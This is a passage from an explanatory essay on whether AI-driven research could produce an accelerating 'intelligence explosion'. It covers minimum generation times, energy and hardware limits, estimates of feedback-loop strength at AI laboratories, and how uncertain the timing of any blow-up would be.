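in which today's progress depends on the level of technology a time T ago. For the first stretch of length T, the right-hand side depends only on levels already reached, so A stays finite. The same is then true of the next stretch, and the one after that. Overlap makes improvements more frequent, but it doesn't shorten the wait between an improvement and the next one that builds on it.

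A delay also weakens any acceleration. Suppose improvements arrive at a rate proportional to efficiency, and efficiency would triple each year if every gain helped further research immediately. If each gain takes four months to help, efficiency grows only 2.3-fold a year. If research then became 100 times as productive, the growth rate would rise 100-fold without the delay but only about 9.5-fold with it.

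Ord published his argument on 28 August 2026, and no detailed published reply seems to have appeared yet. A defender of the continuous models could accept the theorem and say that the minimum time per round might be too short to matter. Signals can't travel faster than light, so every physical loop takes some time, and a strict blow-up was never possible. On this view, the important question is how far growth gets before the rounds stop getting shorter.

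Suppose the first round takes four months and raises efficiency by 44%, a pace that would about triple efficiency each year. Each later round brings the same gain but takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum round length, infinitely many rounds fit into 40 months, so efficiency blows up at that point. The table shows how much a minimum changes this result.

| Shortest possible round | Rounds stop shrinking after | Efficiency gain by then | Growth from then on |
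|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 30 months | 110-fold | 44% a month |
| One week | 38 months | 19,000-fold | 44% a week |
| One day | almost 40 months | 13 million-fold | 44% a day |

None of these paths blows up, but even the slowest settles at an 80-fold gain each year. Ord finds this general pattern plausible, with growth speeding up while automation shortens the rounds, settling into a much faster exponential when they can't get any shorter, and levelling off as the technology approaches its limits. He also warns against taking comfort from the absence of a singularity, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

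A minimum generation time of a month leads to a very different world than a minimum of a day, and outsiders have little information about which is closer to the truth. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

### Limits on computing power and energy

Even if rounds could get shorter forever, the gains would eventually have to stop, because physics limits how much computation a given amount of energy can support. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Conventional chips will probably stop improving long before approaching that limit. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that processors of the present type could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were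 then. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, so growth could stall at the limit of one kind of hardware and resume with another.

The supply of energy adds a second factor. About 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If AI used 20 gigawatts today, using all of that sunlight would give it 8.5 million times as much power. Combined with chips 200 times as efficient, this would allow about 1.7 billion times today's computing power. At the recent pace of 3.3-fold a year, AI would reach that level in 18 years, even without acceleration. In practice, growth would have to stop earlier because people and plants need sunlight too.

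The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so moving into space would allow roughly another 18 years of growth at the same pace. After that, growth would require expanding to other stars. Ord notes that growth beyond the solar system would be slow and at best cubic, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the distance travelled.

Progress could also stop for reasons unrelated to energy. Ord mentions training data that lack information about many fields, and designs such as neural networks that may be far from the best use of a given amount of computing power. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead.

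A few measures of AI can reach infinity without meeting any such limit. If a system stops making mistakes on one kind of task, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen from nearly 100% to 100%. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete half the time. Ord thinks this horizon could become infinite in the same way. The system would then never fail at the types of task METR uses, but it could still lack abilities that those tasks don't test.

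### How far software could improve

The software loop can run on a fixed number of chips, so it is limited by how much more capability better algorithms can get from each chip. The model in Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, includes such a limit. Its other main inputs are r, the returns to parallel research, and the initial speed-up when AI systems take over AI research.

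They measure the result in years of progress at the recent rate, counting gains from both software and computing power. If the two together have raised AI labour about tenfold a year, three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold gain and ten years to a ten-billion-fold gain. In their scenario, software has to supply all of it. Forethought's summary of the paper gives these probabilities:

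| Progress from software alone in less than a year | Probability |
|---|---|
| More than 3 years' worth | about 60% |
| More than 10 years' worth | about 20% |

Predicting the second outcome requires much stronger evidence on r. The record for language models covers almost five orders of magnitude of efficiency, and even over that range the average r is uncertain by a factor of almost three. Ten years of progress would require ten orders of magnitude, and r would have to stay near or above 1 over most of that range.

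Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to suggest what numbers like these could mean. He thinks a million-fold gain in efficiency might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI system, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. If a developer started with 30,000 AI researchers that matched top human experts and thought 30 times as fast as people, by his estimate it would then have 30 million superhuman ones thinking 120 times as fast as people.

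The limit is the model's weakest input. Davidson explained in a comment on the paper that he estimated it by asking various people how algorithms might become more efficient than the human brain and how large they guessed each gain would be, then asking others to review the answers. He accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would make very large explosions more likely. The paper describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its 60% and 20% are therefore best read as informed guesses, and the 20% depends especially heavily on the limit, which nobody has measured.

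### Accurate for most of the way

A ceiling far above the starting point has almost no effect at first. Suppose A follows the hyperbolic equation with ε = 0.1, except that its growth rate is multiplied by (1 − A/A*), where A* is the ceiling. When A reaches 1% of the ceiling, its growth rate is only 1% lower than the original equation predicts. If the ceiling is ten billion times the starting level, the original equation predicts the growth rate to within 1% for the first eight orders of magnitude. Over the last two, its predictions become badly wrong, and A levels off near the ceiling instead of blowing up.

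The technology in the first section triples each year at the start and would blow up after 9.1 years. The next table shows when it would reach various levels and how fast it would be growing by then, ignoring the slowdown just below a ceiling.

| Level reached | With ε = 0.1 | With ε = 0 | Growth rate with ε = 0.1, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5 years | 6.3 years | 2 times |
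| 1 million | 6.8 years | 12.6 years | 4 times |
| 10 billion | 8.2 years | 21 years | 10 times |

With a ceiling at ten billion, the hyperbolic model would be far more useful than the exponential one, even though its singularity would never occur, because it would correctly predict arrival near the ceiling almost 13 years earlier. With a ceiling at 1,000, the two models differ by less than two years, and the growth rate has only doubled when the limit takes effect, about halfway to the predicted blow-up date. Davidson and Houlden's two outcomes correspond to gains of about these sizes, so for software the height of the ceiling may matter as much as whether ε is positive.

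## How strong the loop in AI laboratories is now

Physical ceilings matter only if AI systems improve one another strongly enough to approach them. Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate how strong the software loop is today. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and computing power stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in the terms used here it requires a loop strength above 1. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for full automation. Their rough calculation gives a loop strength below 1, but it relies on weak data.

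### Three links in the loop

The calculation doesn't assume that AI does all the research. It splits the software loop into three links and multiplies them:

loop strength = r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency).

In the simplest model of automated research, the strengths of the last two links multiply to 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers and they do all the work. In today's laboratories, people still do much of the research, which weakens the second link. But better algorithms also make each AI researcher more capable, which strengthens it.

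Cunningham and colleagues use their rough estimate of 1 for r. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. AI models trained with twice as much computing power score about 4.5 points higher. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

The second link is the hardest to measure, and there is almost no direct evidence on it, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points. With r at 1, a 1% increase in research effort leads to another 1% gain in efficiency, so those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%. At that rate, a full point must raise it by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so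 the company would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual response, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. The two models are 16 points apart. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. A year later, in a survey for Anthropic's report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

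### How far to trust the 9%

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their gains at 1.4-fold to twofold. The table shows the loop strength calculated from the formula for these gains and three values of r.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
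| 2-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 4-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.1 |

Only the highest gain combined with the highest r exceeds the threshold. Even the fourfold row may overstate the loop's strength, because a researcher who works four times as fast still needs computing power for experiments. If staff account for a third of research input, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, and the loop strength is 0.19 when r is 1.

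However, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have added much more than the first ones. Suppose research productivity rose 1.4-fold over the first ten points, then reached four times its starting level over the last six. The average would be the same, but the loop strength over the last six points would be 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So the calculation is better evidence that the loop has been weak on average since early 2025 than that it is weak now.

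In a note on METR's website, two of the paper's nine authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration could fade, such as shortages of data or computing power, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the laboratories measure

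AI developers have begun to publish figures about their own research. The table lists the main ones.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of their own productivity gain | about fourfold | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| How often AI made better research decisions than people | 64% for Mythos Preview, 50% for models from 2025 | Anthropic |
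| Share of AI research work that Claude leads | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Share of research computing power that internal coding agents use | up 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Running time of coding agents | 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August 2026 | OpenAI |

These are all companies' measurements of themselves. They all suggest that AI's contribution has increased, and it would be hard to explain all of them if it hadn't. But none of them measures loop strength, which depends on how much faster algorithms improve when AI becomes more capable.

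The share of code that AI writes is especially easy to misread. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and AI adds 400. AI's share is then 80%, and the amount of code has risen fivefold. If the extra lines are mostly tests and small tools that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, research hardly speeds up. And if writing code used to take a fifth of a researcher's time, handing all of it to AI makes the researcher at most 25% faster. A share of 80% also can't rise much further, so it can't show how much the next model will help.

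Anthropic's index of the work that Claude leads is broader. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains that the company divided its research into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published the totals but not the task list or individual ratings, so outsiders can't check them. The index is the closest published figure to f_S, the automated share of software research. If AI had fully taken over 26% of the tasks, they would contribute 0.26 to the loop strength in the four-sector model with r_S at 1. But people still supervise the work that Claude leads, so not all of it counts as automated in that model.

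OpenAI's figures measure how much its agents run, not what they achieve. Li and colleagues call them operational indicators and point out that they aren't estimates of research effort or r. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that people still have to steer the work, and that its researchers also had more computing power, which makes AI's contribution hard to isolate.

Spending would be more informative, because a developer that wants research as cheaply as possible spends on each input in proportion to how much that input adds. If running AI researchers takes 10% of the research budget, 1% more AI labour should raise research effort by 0.1%. Cunningham and colleagues combine this with older estimates implying that one ECI point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI labour. At 30%, the loop would reach the threshold when AI labour took about half of the research budget. At 15%, it would fall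 slightly short even if AI labour took the whole budget.

No laboratory publishes this share. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows only that coding agents used at most 1% of its research computing power six months earlier, because they can't use more than 100% now. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, and how fast their algorithms improve. It would be easier to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

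### Narrow and broad capabilities

A loop strength above 1 would not necessarily mean that AI gets rapidly better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which create value in the rest of the economy. The software loop depends only on the narrow ones. AI could improve quickly at speeding up training code, where a computer can check every attempt, but slowly at messier work for which good training data are scarce.

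Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they keep gaining from better algorithms. Suppose, for example, that A starts at 1 and that a 1% rise in A initially raises broad capability by 1%, but that this effect shrinks in proportion to A^(−0.3). Broad capability then never exceeds about 28 times its starting level, even if A becomes infinite. The narrow loop could therefore blow up in the model while the rest of the economy got a large but limited improvement.

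The distinction is less sharp in practice. Mathematics and much ordinary programming are also easy to check, so a narrow acceleration would have some effect on the economy. An AI system that only optimises algorithms might discover one that learns from very few examples, which would help with almost everything else.

For now, AI's effects look much smaller outside the laboratories than inside them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Either a narrow acceleration or slow adoption of broadly capable systems could explain this result.

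The distinction also affects the 15% threshold, because the calculation treats capability as a single number. A point gained on the index through better coding may help research much more than a point gained through general knowledge.

### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. In the usual model, enough first-year computer science students could do the work of any leading AI researcher, and enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. Tadepalli instead models research as a set of complementary tasks, with θ below 1 and a fixed number of people and chips. Progress in AI raises f, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and lets each chip do more work on those tasks.

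An explosion then needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough. If AI does more work per chip but takes over new tasks too slowly, the remaining human tasks limit research. If it takes over tasks without doing more work per chip, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Tadepalli therefore measures how fast work per chip grows, and how fast the ceiling that human tasks put on research effort rises, each relative to the growth of research effort. If both ratios are above 1, the model blows up in finite time.

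For the first ratio, Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth into one, a 2.5-fold gain each year. The most relevant of the four tracks the price of getting a fixed score on graduate-level science questions from openly available models. After adjusting for better hardware, that price fell 3.2-fold a year. Staff at leading developers grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the ratio of the efficiency growth rate to the staff growth rate is 1.07.

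The second ratio depends on f, which Tadepalli infers from METR's time horizon. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of METR's own test tasks suggest that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. With θ at 0.61, the ratio is 3.45.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of them. That share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so Tadepalli stresses that it isn't the probability of an explosion. The ratio for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs together.

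The efficiency result also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only staff. If effort tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume when they include computing power, the ratio would fall from 1.07 to 0.84. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

Anthropic's index casts some doubt on the second ratio. At the time horizon's recent rate of growth, Tadepalli's conversion implies that the human share of research work falls by about 70% in six months. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude did not lead fell from about 99% to 74%, or by a quarter. At this slower pace, the ratio would be about 0.8 instead of 3.45. The comparison is rough, because Claude may be able to lead tasks that Anthropic hasn't yet given it. Still, it suggests that time horizons may greatly overstate how fast AI takes over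 research, in which case efficiency isn't the only obstacle.

Tadepalli's 49% and the loop strength of 0.56 are compatible. The 0.56 measures the feedback since early 2025, while people still did most of the research. Tadepalli's ratios describe how strong the loop would be if recent trends continued until AI did nearly all the research.

### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

A loop could pass the threshold without any visible change in the pace of progress. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a "reproduction number", a local version of loop strength. It compares the extra research productivity from an improvement with the rate at which research gets harder, including only gains that survive testing and reach the next AI system. When this number rises just above 1, the effects of each improvement start to grow, but very slowly at first. A developer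 that spends much more on research can progress rapidly even with a reproduction number well below 1.

The length of the development cycle limits how fast an improvement's effects can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, its effects can grow by at most 44% a year, however much a developer spends.

Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose there are three laboratories, and an improvement of size 1 in any of them leads to a further improvement of 0.7 through that laboratory's own research and 0.2 in each of the other two. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they have a reproduction number of 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1. Measurements from a single company could therefore miss a loop that runs through the whole industry.

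No one has measured these quantities, and Burtsev chose the values in the paper's scenarios to illustrate the mechanism. In one scenario, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet feedback still shortens the time to a very advanced AI system from 96 years to 74.

### How uncertain the date would be

Even if r were known exactly, the date of a blow-up would still depend on when researchers happened to make their discoveries. Li and colleagues add this randomness to the single-loop model by having improvements arrive at random times, and more often as AI gets better. They prove that the threshold for r is still 1.

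An illustrative calculation assumes an r of 1.39 and a starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. If every improvement doubles AI's capability, blow-up takes 19 months on average, and between about 10 and 32 months in 90% of cases. If each improvement adds only 5%, random variation averages out and the typical deviation is under two months. The input values come from a working paper by Chan and colleagues and include a λ of 1.4, although duplicated work should normally keep λ below 1.

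Uncertainty about r matters more. With r ranging from roughly 0.7 to 2.1, the model blows up in 74% of cases. Among those cases, the median time to blow-up is 17 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7% take more than ten. The average time is infinite because blow-up takes extremely long when r is just above 1.

A fixed delay before each improvement starts to help research rules out a blow-up, as in Ord's argument about generation times. Li and colleagues calculate that, in the long run, the logarithm of A is instead multiplied by r during each delay. With a delay of three months and the same r, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. A thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain after 6.4 months and a trillionfold gain after another 6.4.

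How early could an observer tell such an acceleration from steady exponential growth? Each improvement makes the next ones arrive faster, by a proportion ℓ = ε ln(1 + h), where h is the size of an improvement. For a 5% risk of error in either direction, Li and colleagues show that an observer has to see about

3.2 × ℓ^(−2/3)

improvements when ℓ is small. If every improvement adds 5%, that is about 45 of them. AI would then be nine times as capable as at the start, with about seven months left on average. If every improvement doubles capability, the formula gives about eight. AI would by then be more than 200 times as capable, with only about two months left.

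These figures are for an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows in advance both the normal pace and how strong the acceleration would be. Outsiders see only papers and new models, often months after the work was done.
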